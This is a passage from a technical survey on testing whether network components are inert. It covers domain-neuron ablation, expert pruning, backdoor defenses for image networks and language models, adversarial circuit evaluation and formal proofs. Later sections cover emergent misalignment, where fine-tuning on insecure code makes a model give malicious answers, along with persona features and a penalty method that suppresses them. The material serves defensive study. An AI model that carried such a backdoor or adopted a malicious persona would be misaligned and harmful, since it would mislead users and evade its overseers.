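| GSM8K | 97.1 | 97.0 | 96.6 | 1.0 |
| MATH-500 | 96.8 | 97.6 | 95.8 | 2.6 |
| C-Eval | 84.4 | 83.7 | 82.8 | 37.4 |

In all six models, removing the top code neurons cut both programming scores to 0.4 percent or less, while removing the low-ranked ones changed the programming and mathematics scores by less than five points. Removing random neurons did far less damage, so the number removed can't explain the drop.

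But these results don't show that the code neurons matter only for code. Zhou and colleagues tested each removal only on tasks from the matching domain, and they didn't exclude neurons shared by several domains. Some of the collapse may be general damage, which especially affects programs and long calculations because one mistake can ruin the answer. Han and colleagues' cross-domain tests are better evidence of specialization. Similarly, the low-ranked neurons were tested only in the domains used to score them, so the results can't rule out a role elsewhere.

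The format of a task can matter as much as its subject. The C-Eval result in the table comes from removing the neurons that ranked highest on Chinese multiple-choice questions. When Zhou and colleagues removed the neurons that ranked highest on free-form Chinese text, the model still scored 76.8 percent on C-Eval. Across all subjects and models, the top neurons for the two formats overlapped by only 35 percent. This is another reason not to rely on multiple-choice tests for a model that will be used to write.

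Removing Qwen1.5-MoE's top neurons for medical multiple-choice questions seemed to help it on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions with the answers "yes", "no" and "maybe". Its score rose from 14.6 to 46.4 percent. The original model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions. Without those neurons, it mostly answered "yes" or "no", which are correct more often, but it got all 55 "maybe" questions wrong.

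### Expert pruning and calibration data

A mixture-of-experts model needs a lot of memory because all its experts must be available, even though each token uses only a few. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each layer and uses 8 per token. Expert pruning deletes whole experts, usually the ones that seem least useful on calibration data, and the router chooses among the rest.

In ordinary models of this kind, a single expert can matter for several domains. Zhou and colleagues found that each domain's most important neurons are concentrated in a minority of experts, but these experts also contain important neurons for other domains. Deleting an expert that looks useless for one domain can therefore hurt several others.

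How often the router picks an expert is a poor guide to its value, and rarely picked experts can be worth more than those it picks all the time. In *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) kept a few experts from each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, joined them into an ordinary network, and trained it to imitate the original. When they chose experts by how often the router picked them, the new network averaged about 37 percent on five tests. Choosing them by how much weight the router gave them on the tokens where it did pick them raised the average to 40 percent or slightly more. Also choosing experts that differed from one another raised it to between 42 and 43 percent.

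Changing the domain of the calibration data made less difference in that study, moving the final accuracy by only 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (Salim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also reports similar averages across calibration sets when the model gpt-oss-20b was pruned without retraining. The average over two tests was 49.7 percent with mathematics problems as calibration data, 50.3 with web text and 50.8 with a private collection of Chinese text.

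The averages hide a trade-off, however. Compared with calibrating on web text, calibrating on mathematics gave a higher score on mathematics questions (40.8 against 38.9 percent) but a lower one on MMLU (58.5 against 61.7). All three pruned models also beat the original's average of 46.4 percent, which suggests that the original's scores understate its ability. Kim and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b scores 49 percent on MMLU without its usual chat format and 72 percent with it. Differences of one or two points are therefore hard to interpret.

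Calibration data can matter far more. Zhou and colleagues used an existing method to remove half the neurons from every expert in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, calibrating the method on 128 texts from either GSM8K or MBPP. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Calibration data | GSM8K | MBPP | HumanEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 97.1 | 86.6 | 98.2 | 85.0 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 81.1 | 11.2 | 12.8 | 64.1 |
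| MBPP (programming) | 52.3 | 52.4 | 73.2 | 66.3 |

With the same method, number of texts and amount removed, the choice of calibration data changed the HumanEval score by 60 points and the MMLU score by only 2.

That contrast probably explains much of the disagreement between the studies. Kim and colleagues measured final accuracy on five general multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, none of which required the model to write a program or a long calculation. Their networks also had little accuracy to lose. Guessing would average 30 percent on those tests and their best network in the main comparison reached 43.4 percent, so a shift of 1.0 to 1.6 points is about a tenth of its margin over guessing. Retraining may also have repaired some of the differences.

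Salim and colleagues found that, across seven languages, calibrating on English alone worked about as well as calibrating on the test language when they removed a moderate number of experts. When they removed more, the models calibrated only on English got worse faster.

Calibrating on a broad mixture of data doesn't solve the problem when an engineer removes a large share of the model. Zhou and colleagues removed half of Qwen3-30B-A3B's expert neurons using eleven groups of text that covered several subjects and formats. The model's MMLU score fell only from 79.5 to 73.3 percent, but its HumanEval score fell from 87.2 to 0.6 percent. When they calibrated on only the five groups of free-form text, the HumanEval score was 63.4 percent, but the model kept 80 percent of its performance on multiple-choice tests instead of 91. They also used fewer texts in this second test (640 instead of 1,408),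 but that is unlikely to have caused the improvement.

They also tested a version of the same model from which other researchers had removed half the experts, using general text and code as calibration data. It scored 87.8 percent on HumanEval but only 50.2 percent on MMLU. Both versions had lost about the same number of weights. An engineer who tested the first version only on MMLU, or this one only on HumanEval, could have concluded that half of the model's expert weights were nearly useless.

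### Scoring components on several domains

Testing a component on several domains helps only if the tester keeps each domain's result separate, because an average over domains can hide a large effect in one of them. An average over tokens can likewise hide the effect of a component that rarely fires.

The largest effect on any domain is a safer basis for a claim of inertness. If a service receives a share π₁ of its inputs from domain D₁, a share π₂ from D₂ and so on, the component's average effect in that service is

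Δ(c, mixture) = π₁Δ(c, D₁) + π₂Δ(c, D₂) + … + π_kΔ(c, D_k).

If a component's effect is within the tolerance on every tested domain, the component is inert on any mixture of those domains, because a weighted average can't be larger in magnitude than its largest term. A small average effect across the domains shows only that the component is inert on a mixture with the proportions the tester used.

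Zhou and colleagues compared two ways of ranking neurons for pruning, by the sum of their scores over all domains and by their highest score on any domain, and found that neither was always better. For the highest-score ranking, they first divided each score by the total for its domain and layer, so that domains with large activations would not dominate. This ranking preserved more performance in five of six models when they removed 10 percent of the neurons, but the sum did better in five of six when they removed half. This is probably because light pruning can keep every specialized neuron, while heavy pruning has to remove some of them to keep the neurons that many domains share.

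A tester can put this into practice as follows:

1. List the domains that the network will meet, treating languages and task formats as separate domains. Include free-form writing if the network will write.
2. Measure each component's effect on each domain separately, and record the average and the largest effect.
3. Repeat the measurement on fresh text for any component near the tolerance, because the largest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high.
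4. Remove all the components that passed, test the network on every domain, and compare the result with removing the same number of random components from the same layers.
5. State which domains the test covered and which plausible ones it left out.

The last step matters because the guarantee for mixtures doesn't cover untested domains. Other people can check and extend a claim such as "inert on English prose, Python code and Chinese exam questions, at a tolerance of 0.001 nats; not tested on medical notes or legal contracts."

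## Testing against hidden triggers and worst-case inputs

A tester's list of domains can't cover an input that somebody has kept secret. A backdoor is misbehavior that an attacker trains into a network to appear only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. The network works normally on clean inputs, which lack the trigger. The neurons responsible for the backdoor may be inactive on all clean data, so they would look inert in an ablation test on that data.

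### Deleting the neurons that are silent on clean data

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) reproduced three backdoors from earlier research. One network recognized faces with 97.8 percent accuracy but identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as the same wrong person. Another misclassified spoken digits when the recording contained a certain noise pattern, and the third misclassified traffic signs with a sticky note on them. In the face and speech networks, some neurons responded to the trigger but hardly at all to clean inputs.

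This suggested a defense in which the defender deletes neurons because they look inert:

1. Run the network on clean inputs and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Delete the neuron with the lowest average and measure accuracy on clean inputs again.
3. Repeat until that accuracy has fallen by more than 4 percent, then stop.

The deletions happen in three phases. The first neurons deleted respond to neither clean inputs nor the trigger, so nothing changes. The next ones respond only to the trigger, so the attack begins to fail while clean accuracy stays about the same. The last ones respond to clean inputs, and deleting them lowers accuracy until the stopping rule ends the deletions.

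The defender can't measure the second phase without the trigger. In these networks, the attack's success rate dropped sharply only after 68 to 82 percent of the layer's neurons had been pruned. A defender who stopped after pruning half would have left all three backdoors working. The stopping rule avoids this by having the defender continue until the pruning does some harm.

In fine-pruning, the defender prunes the network and then fine-tunes it on clean data to restore its accuracy. The table shows how often the trigger still worked after each treatment.

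| Network | No defense | Pruning only | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% |

Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The attack success rates for traffic signs stay high partly because any misreading of a marked sign counts as a success.

According to Liu and colleagues, fine-tuning alone is weak because training on clean data doesn't change the weights of neurons that stay inactive on it. This can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning alone did remove the backdoor from the face network.

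The defense assumes that the backdoor uses neurons that are inactive on clean inputs. Some later backdoors use neurons that are also active on clean inputs, so ranking neurons by their activity on clean data can miss them.

The defense also assumes that the clean data represent everything the network should be able to do. A neuron that responds only to a rare but genuine traffic sign is as inactive on these data as a backdoor neuron, so the defense would delete it too. If the sign is also missing from the fine-tuning data, fine-tuning won't restore the network's ability to recognize it.

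### Searching for the backdoor

Inactivity on clean data has proved an unreliable sign that a neuron is part of a backdoor. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, tested five defenses against 12 backdoors in networks that classify CIFAR-10 images, giving each defense 500 clean images. Fine-pruning reduced the attacks' average success rate only from 96 to 56 percent and lowered clean accuracy from 93.5 to 85.8 percent. For one backdoor, the attack's success rate rose from 72 to 85 percent after fine-pruning.

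Newer defenses disturb the network and look for neurons that react unusually. One of them, adversarial neuron pruning, deletes the neurons that are most sensitive to small, deliberately harmful disturbances. It reduced the average success rate to 14 percent. Reconstructive neuron pruning, the team's own method, reduced it to 5 percent and kept clean accuracy at 92.2 percent. It works as follows:

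1. Train the network to get the clean images wrong until it does no better than guessing. This mostly damages the neurons that handle clean images and leaves the backdoor intact.
2. Freeze the damaged weights and give each filter a multiplier between 0 and 1. Adjust the multipliers so that the network gets the same images right again.
3. Go back to the original network and delete the filters whose multipliers fell close to zero.

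After the first step, the network tends to give the backdoor's target label to every clean image. Recovery therefore probably requires turning down the filters that push toward that label, which would explain why the multipliers expose them. Against one simple backdoor, deleting 41 neurons reduced the attack's success rate from 100 to 0.2 percent. The method is not guaranteed to work against new attacks, and on some compact networks, removing the backdoor greatly reduced accuracy.

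In a language model, a defender can search for the trigger as well as the neurons. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) look for tokens that make a model treat a harmful request like a harmless one. They use these tokens to identify the neurons involved, then prune about 0.1 percent of the model's neurons. Across six models, this cut the success rate of attacks by more than 95 percent, while the models kept 97 percent of their ordinary performance on average. The search doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because the backdoored models also responded to other words. But it is designed for backdoors that unlock harmful answers, so it might miss backdoors with other effects.

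A defender may also need to look for directions in the weight changes rather than individual neurons. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared how backdoored and clean fine-tuning changed the weights of models that answer questions about images. They split each set of changes into its main directions. Most directions in the two sets were within 30 degrees of each other, but one in the backdoored set was more than 70 degrees from any in the clean set. Subtracting that direction reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero.

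When Yang and colleagues kept only that direction, the attack rarely worked, so the backdoor also depended on changes that served the ordinary task. Earlier defenses, including fine-pruning, left in place at least 93 percent of the squared size of the weight changes along the backdoor's directions. Such a direction can involve many neurons that are also used for the ordinary task, and a list of silent neurons would not isolate it then. A defender needs the weights from before fine-tuning and a few clean examples to find the direction.

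### Circuits that fail on particular inputs

Even without an attacker, a component may matter on only a few inputs, and an average can hide its effect. This is a problem for claims about circuits, because researchers usually check a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring the average difference between its predictions and the full model's.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found a similar problem when they simplified a single attention head. They trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep. An attention head compares lists of numbers, called queries and keys, to determine where to attend. The researchers reduced these lists to as few as four dimensions, keeping those that captured most of the variation in a sample of the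 training data.

The simplified network made nearly all the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns that had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect but the simplified network often disagreed with it, so the discarded dimensions mattered there even though they had seemed unnecessary on the training patterns.

A simplified network can also do better than the original. When Friedman and colleagues made the head put all its attention on its highest-scoring token, the network behaved like the original on every test set except the one with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. A researcher who studied only the simplified network would therefore have overestimated how well the original handles deeper nesting.

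The problem also appeared in networks that predict the next character of code. When the networks were trained on Java, the simplified and original versions agreed less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. For one head that helps repeat names from earlier in the code, agreement on repeated words was 75 percent on Java and as low as 61 percent on another language. Deeper nesting in Java code made no clear difference to agreement. The networks were small, and the experiments removed dimensions from a head's queries and keys rather than whole components.

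For whole circuits, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, compared the worst cases with the average. They tested three published circuits:

- the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small
- a circuit in the same model that completes a range of years, such as "from the year 1694 to 16", where any number above 94 is acceptable
- a circuit in a smaller model that names the next parameter in the description of a Python function

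They ran each circuit on one prompt and set everything outside the circuit to its values from a second prompt. They then measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the full model's predicted probabilities and the circuit's, which is zero if the two are identical. The table covers a million pairs of prompts per task. The prompts in each pair shared features the circuit isn't supposed to need, such as the place and the object in the indirect object task.

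| Task | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Python parameter | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Range of years | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

On the indirect object task, the worst pair's divergence is 15 times the average. The prompts with large divergences look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives away a necklace. The full model's top prediction for the recipient is Stephen, but the circuit's is Jacob.

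When any two prompts could be paired, the average divergences rose to between 2.09 and 5.15 and the worst to between 5.31 and 14.64. In the indirect object task, many of the worst prompts mentioned a kiss or a necklace, though others mentioned a basketball. In the Python task, seven of the ten worst pairs took their replacement values from the same prompt, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit often predicted "file" even though that word wasn't in the prompt it had to complete.

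The years circuit did much better. Even on its ten worst pairs, its top prediction matched the full model's. The worst pairs combined a late year such as 1694, for which few answers are acceptable, with replacement values from a year ending in 01, for which nearly all answers are acceptable.

The paper suggests that some parts outside the indirect object circuit are dormant in most contexts and become active when the prompt mentions something romantic. This is plausible, but the experiments didn't identify any such parts, and the prompts used only eight different objects.

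The errors involving "file" show that parts outside the circuit can change the answer, but not that the full model needs those parts for the original prompt, because the wrong word came from the replacement values. This is the spoofing that Li and Janson describe. Keeping the object and place the same reduces the problem, but the replacement values still come from a prompt with different names. The worst pairs came from a random sample of a million, so a deliberate search might find larger divergences.

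### Proving that a circuit matches the model

For small networks, a tester can sometimes prove a limit on the difference between a circuit and the full network. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a circuit C input-robust on a set of inputs Z, at tolerance δ, if

‖f_C(z | rest = α) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z.

Here f(z) is the full network's output, and f_C(z | rest = α) is the output when the components outside C have the fixed values α, such as zero. The bars measure the size of the difference. Z consists of small regions around chosen images. Each region contains every image in which no pixel differs from the chosen image by more than ε, which is too many images to test one by one.

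To check the condition, Hadad and colleagues join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network that feeds the same image to both. A program called a verifier searches for any image in Z on which the two outputs differ by more than δ. It calculates upper and lower bounds on the outputs over all of Z at once. If these bounds are too loose to show whether such an image exists, it splits the problem into smaller cases and repeats the calculation. It may run out of time before finding an answer.

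The search for a circuit starts with the full network and goes through its components one by one, deleting each component if the remaining circuit still passes the check. For comparison, an ordinary search checked only the chosen images. In the main experiment, each circuit had to work for three images of the same kind.

| Task | Components in the network | Circuit size, checking only the images | Share of those circuits that hold over the region | Circuit size with a proof | Time to find it with a proof |
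|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Steering an aircraft on a runway | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The proved circuits are only slightly larger than those from the ordinary search, but the comparison favors the proof-based method because the ordinary search checked just three images. Hadad and colleagues did not compare their method with a search that also tested random or deliberately difficult images from the region.

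The result also depends on what the check measures. In the three classification tasks, it measures only the logit of the correct class. For the digits, that logit could change by up to 2, enough to change the odds of the correct class by a factor of about 7, and the other logits could change by any amount. A circuit can therefore pass and still give a different answer. When the check instead required the correct class to keep at least half of its lead over the runner-up, 73 percent of the ordinary digit circuits passed over the region, compared with 19.2 percent under the original check.

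A proof can leave out fewer components as the region grows. For the digits, increasing ε from 0.005 to 0.05 raised the average size of a proved circuit from 14.5 to 28.8 neurons, nearly the whole network. At ε = 0.05, the proved circuit contained about 16 neurons that the ordinary search had left out. Some of these may not matter, because the method can delete a neuron only if the verifier finishes its proof in time.

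Proving that a circuit matches the full network on every input also doesn't show that each component outside the circuit is inert. Suppose three components, a, b and c, each output x, and the network's output is a − b + c = x. Deleting a and b together leaves c = x, so c alone is a perfect circuit. But deleting only a changes the output to 0, and deleting only b changes it to 2x, so neither component is inert on its own.

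Hadad and colleagues give a condition that rules this out. The circuit must stay within the tolerance when the other components have any values they can produce across a region at least as large as Z, not just when they have one fixed set of values. Adding components back to such a circuit can't push it over the tolerance, so any subset of the components outside it can safely be replaced with values from that region. The proof also requires that any values the components can produce separately can occur together, which is often untrue of a real network.

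These networks are much smaller than a language model. The digit network has 10,479 weights, and each of the four networks has at most 72 components. Verifiers can check some properties of image networks with millions of weights, but transformers remain difficult to verify.

### What to say about a component outside the circuit

Suppose a researcher leaves a component out of a circuit and wants to claim that it doesn't matter for the task. The claim they can make depends on how they searched for inputs on which it does matter.

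| Evidence | What a large effect shows | What finding no large effect shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of inputs | The component matters on the inputs that showed it | Large effects are probably rare on inputs from the same distribution |
| Deliberate search for bad inputs | The component matters on at least one input, which may be very unusual | This search did not find such an input |
| Proof over a region | If the verifier returns an example, the component matters there | No input in the region exceeds the tolerance, for this ablation and these weights |

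Testing on a random sample of inputs can put a numerical bound on how common large effects are, but that bound is little help against an attacker who chooses the inputs. A search is better at finding rare failures, but finding none doesn't establish such a bound. A search that finds nothing is more convincing if the same method can find backdoors that the tester has planted in similar networks. It also has to cover the right kind of input, since a search for trigger words won't find a trigger that depends on the topic of a conversation.

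Of random sampling, search and proof, only a proof can rule out every bad input in a set, but the set may not include the inputs that matter. In the case of the face network with the sunglasses backdoor, a random sample of ordinary photographs would almost never include the sunglasses that trigger it. A proof covering tiny changes to each pixel wouldn't help either, because no such change adds sunglasses to a face. A search for patterns that make many different faces look like the same person might find the trigger, though a failed search wouldn't prove that there isn't one.

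With any of the three, a researcher who removed all the components outside the circuit at once can make a claim only about those components as a group.

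## Testing what fine-tuning does to quiet components

Even a proof that a component is inert holds only for the weights the verifier checked, and fine-tuning changes those weights. The gradient partly determines whether fine-tuning can bring an unused component into use. It gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. Training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and a weight with a gradient of zero stays where it is.

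### Dead and quiet neurons

Take a neuron with input x, input weight w, output weight v and an adjustable constant b. It computes h = max(0, wx + b) and adds vh to the network's output. Write g for the rate at which the loss changes as that output rises. While the neuron fires, its gradients are

gh for v, gvx for w, and gv for b.

When wx + b is below zero, h is zero and a tiny change to w or b leaves it at zero, so all three gradients are zero. If this holds for every input in the fine-tuning data, the neuron is dead on that data. A quiet neuron fires but contributes little, so its gradients can be small but nonzero.

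Suppose that a network's output is the sum of two neurons' contributions, and that x = 1 on all the reference data.

| Neuron | w | b | v | h | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (dead) | 1 | −3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B (quiet) | 1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Ablating either neuron changes the output by at most 0.01, so both may look inert. Suppose the network is then fine-tuned to output 1 on the same input, with half the squared error as the loss. At the start, g = 0.01 − 1 = −0.99. Neuron A's gradients are all zero, and neuron B's are all −0.099. If each step moves the weights by half the gradient, B's contribution grows from 0.01 to 0.03, 0.08, 0.23, 0.55 and 0.95 in five steps, while A's stays at zero. B's growth starts slowly because the gradient for v depends on h, the gradient for h's weights depends on v, and h and v are both small at first. A tester who stopped after two steps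 would still see a small effect.

Neuron A is dead only on these data. It fires whenever x is above 3, so a fine-tuning set that includes x = 4 can change it. It can also start firing partway through training if changes in earlier layers raise its input. Many current language models replace max(0, ·) with a smooth curve that has a small gradient below zero, so few of their neurons are strictly dead.

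Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each gradient by a running measure of its size, so the first update depends almost entirely on the gradient's sign. B's small gradients would then move its weights about as far as large gradients would, while A's weights would not move.

Fine-tuning can bring a cancelled neuron into use without changing the neuron itself, even if the cancellation was exact. If a neuron contributes 1 and a later component adds c = −0.9 times that contribution, the neuron's own gradient shrinks to a tenth, because the later component would cancel most of any increase. But the gradient of c is still g × 1, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the combined output. If training moves c from −0.9 to −0.8, the net effect doubles from 0.1 to 0.2.

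### Relearning a pruned concept

Neurons can also take over the function of deleted neurons. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained three small language models to label names of people, places and organizations. They ranked the neurons by how differently they responded to place names and other words, deleted the top half, and retrained the models on the same task.

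In DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters, the deletion cut the F1 score (which combines how many of the model's labels are right with how many names it finds) from 0.937 to 0.034. After two passes through the training data, the score was back to 0.915. Retraining reduced the last layer's share of the neurons most closely tied to place names from 22 to 9 percent, while layer 4's share rose from 14 to 20 percent, the largest of the six layers. In GPT-2, the concept spread almost evenly across the layers. Neurons that took up place names had often responded to related words before, though Lo and colleagues caution that this pattern is loose. For example, one neuron that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" came to respond to "Maltese" and "Damascus".

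The quick recovery doesn't show that knowledge of place names survived the pruning. The models originally learned the task in three epochs, so two may have been enough to relearn most of it from scratch. The ranking is also doubtful in DistilGPT2, where deleting a random half of the neurons lowered the F1 score from 0.443 to 0.219, while deleting the top-ranked half lowered it only from 0.434 to 0.385.

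A better test compares relearning with first-time learning. *Lost but not erased* (2026) did this with speech models that had learned German and then switched abruptly to French. When trained on German again, these models reached 70 percent accuracy in 14.3 percent fewer steps than models that had never encountered the language. Swapping the earliest layers between the two kinds of model reduced this advantage more than swapping other parts, so those layers probably held much of the trace of German.

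### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also produce behavior that was not in the new data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with insecure code as the answers, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. A leading explanation is that the model learned features for many kinds of character during pretraining, including malicious ones, and that fine-tuning strengthens the malicious features because they make insecure code more likely. The strengthened features then affect answers on other subjects too.

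In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such features with an SAE they had trained on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. They ran the model on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning it on bad answers, and selected the 1,000 of the SAE's 2.1 million features whose average activity rose most. They then steered the model with each feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations. The ten features with the strongest effect on misalignment included several for sarcasm. The strongest, the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

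The toxic persona feature also became more active before the model's behavior changed. When only 5 percent of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the feature's activity rose substantially, but the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Fine-tuning the misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code was enough to cut its misalignment score to 0.1 percent.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of analysis on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Only 7 to 27 percent of SAE features changed their average activity, and a small fraction of features accounted for most of the total change. Fine-tuning may also have affected features that showed no change. The researchers used the same 44 prompts, and a feature that never fires on them shows no change by definition, so the percentage probably reflects how many features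 the prompts activated.

The size of a feature's change in activity also did not correlate with the effect of steering, so it was a poor guide to the feature's importance. Most of the features with the largest changes related to things like the structure of a conversation. Vetter and colleagues therefore chose about 30 candidates per model by their apparent meaning, and a fifth of these caused misalignment when added. One feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62 percent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning. Features picked at random from those with large changes almost never had such an effect.

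Persona features seem to form early in pretraining. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted directions for traits such as "evil" from OLMo-3-7B after just 0.22 percent of its pretraining. These directions still steered the finished model, although they pointed only roughly the same way as the ones extracted later.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, identified the relevant directions before any misaligned fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processed the same responses twice, after one prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and another that described the same speaker as cautious. Since the words of the response were identical, the difference in activations came from the description. Four subject areas gave strongly overlapping sets of directions. Nadaf then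 tested the shared set in three ways:

- Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Removing random directions left the rate at 27.5 percent.
- Adding them to the original model, with no fine-tuning, made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned.
- Removing them from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only about 36 percent of the misalignment.

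In the first test, the model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice in its training data, with its score for giving that advice falling from 0.902 to zero. The directions may therefore be needed to portray any reckless character, not just a broadly misaligned one. The third result suggests that the behavior doesn't depend on these directions alone once training is complete, although removing them at that stage may be a weaker intervention.

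### Holding the features down

If fine-tuning turns up a few existing features, a developer might prevent misalignment by penalizing that. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used steering tests to choose 20 SAE features in layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. During fine-tuning, they ran a frozen copy of the original model on the same text and added a penalty to the loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × average over tokens of Σ max(0, z − z₀)²

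Here z is a feature's activity in the model being fine-tuned, z₀ is its activity in the frozen copy, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is zero unless the feature's activity rises above z₀. The sign flips for features that become less active in misaligned models.

Without the penalty, fine-tuning on bad financial advice made 40 percent of answers to unrelated prompts misaligned. A penalty of λ = 1,000 reduced this to 21 percent. Raising λ to 100,000 reduced it to 2.8 percent, but 12 percent of answers were incoherent. Penalizing the same 20 features also worked for other kinds of bad training data. Averaged over six domains, a penalty of λ = 13,000 reduced misalignment by 93 percent, increased incoherent answers by 2.72 percentage points, and reduced performance on the narrow task (giving bad advice) by 4.14 percent. Penalizing random features did not achieve this.

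These results came from one epoch of training. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. They considered three explanations: the features might have changed meaning, later layers might have learned to get around the penalty, or earlier layers might have started using other directions in layer 20 that the penalty didn't cover.

The evidence suggests that misalignment returned through other directions in layer 20. The SAE still reconstructed the activations well, which is weak evidence against a change in the features' meaning. Freezing all the layers after layer 20 did not prevent the return, so changes in those layers were not necessary. Repeating the search on the newly misaligned model found more features in layer 20 that could steer its behavior, and adding these to the penalty kept misalignment lower during long training.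 A feature outside the first 20 could therefore look unimportant after one epoch but contribute to misalignment later.

### Old features or new ones

Fine-tuning might instead build something new. The SAE results can't rule this out, because OpenAI and Vetter and colleagues used SAEs trained on models without the misaligned fine-tuning. Such an SAE describes the fine-tuned model's activity using only the features the SAE has already learned, so it may miss a new direction or split it among old ones. Steering also can't rule it out, since it shows that an old feature can cause misalignment but not that fine-tuning relied on that feature alone.

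Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found evidence that the effect of fine-tuning on quiet components depends on the method. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the same insecure code using both full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a restricted correction to them. A LoRA's rank is the number of independent directions that the correction to each weight matrix can use.

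| Result | LoRA, rank 32 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 3.41% | 0.34% |
| Weight change along the persona direction, relative to chance | 3.7 times | 1.4 times |

Within LoRA, misalignment fell from 10.4 percent at rank 1 to 1.3 percent at rank 64. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a restricted update has to reuse the persona direction, while an unrestricted one can build a dedicated solution for insecure code. They infer this solution from the lack of misalignment and the pattern of weight changes, but didn't find it inside the model. The pattern also did not appear when they used a persona direction from an independent source. In the 7B and 14B versions of the model, misalignment was low at every rank. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22 percent of the 32B model's answers misaligned, so an unrestricted update doesn't always keep the effect narrow.

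They also found that steering the 7B model away from the persona direction while it learned bad medical advice raised misalignment from about 24 to 50 percent, and that random directions did not have this effect. The increase has a simpler explanation than a new mechanism. As Nadaf notes, constantly subtracting a direction gives training something to compensate for. The model can learn to push harder toward the persona, and that push remains when the steering stops.

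Fine-tuning could also build new connections to old features. When Nadaf prevented the weights from changing along the persona directions, 26.6 percent of answers were misaligned, almost the same as the 26.7 percent without that restriction. The changes must have worked through other directions, and existing weights in later layers may have turned those changes into persona activity.

Other findings suggest that different fine-tunes share at least some mechanisms. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads by their contribution to a misalignment direction, and the same heads held three of the top five positions in every fine-tuned model. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), a model's activations on a prompt before fine-tuning can predict how misaligned its answer will be afterwards.

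Reuse of old features is therefore the better-supported explanation for the effects of LoRA, which Nadaf, Vetter and colleagues, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu all used. There is less evidence for this explanation in full fine-tuning, which gives a model more room to form new features. A more direct test would be to train an SAE jointly on activations from the model before and after fine-tuning, then look for features that only the fine-tuned version uses.

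### Choosing data, learning rate and length

To test whether fine-tuning brings a component into use, a tester should fine-tune the intact model, then ablate the component and measure the effect on both the reference data and the new data. Deleting the component before fine-tuning, as in experiments that prune a model before misaligned training, instead tests whether the model can learn without it. The two tests can give different results. In BLOCK-EM, 20 features accounted for most of the misalignment after one epoch, but with longer training the model became misaligned without those features becoming more active.

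The fine-tuning data should activate the component. The tester can check this in advance by recording how often the component fires on the new data and how large its gradients are. If it never fires on that data, a null result is only weak evidence about what would happen with other data.

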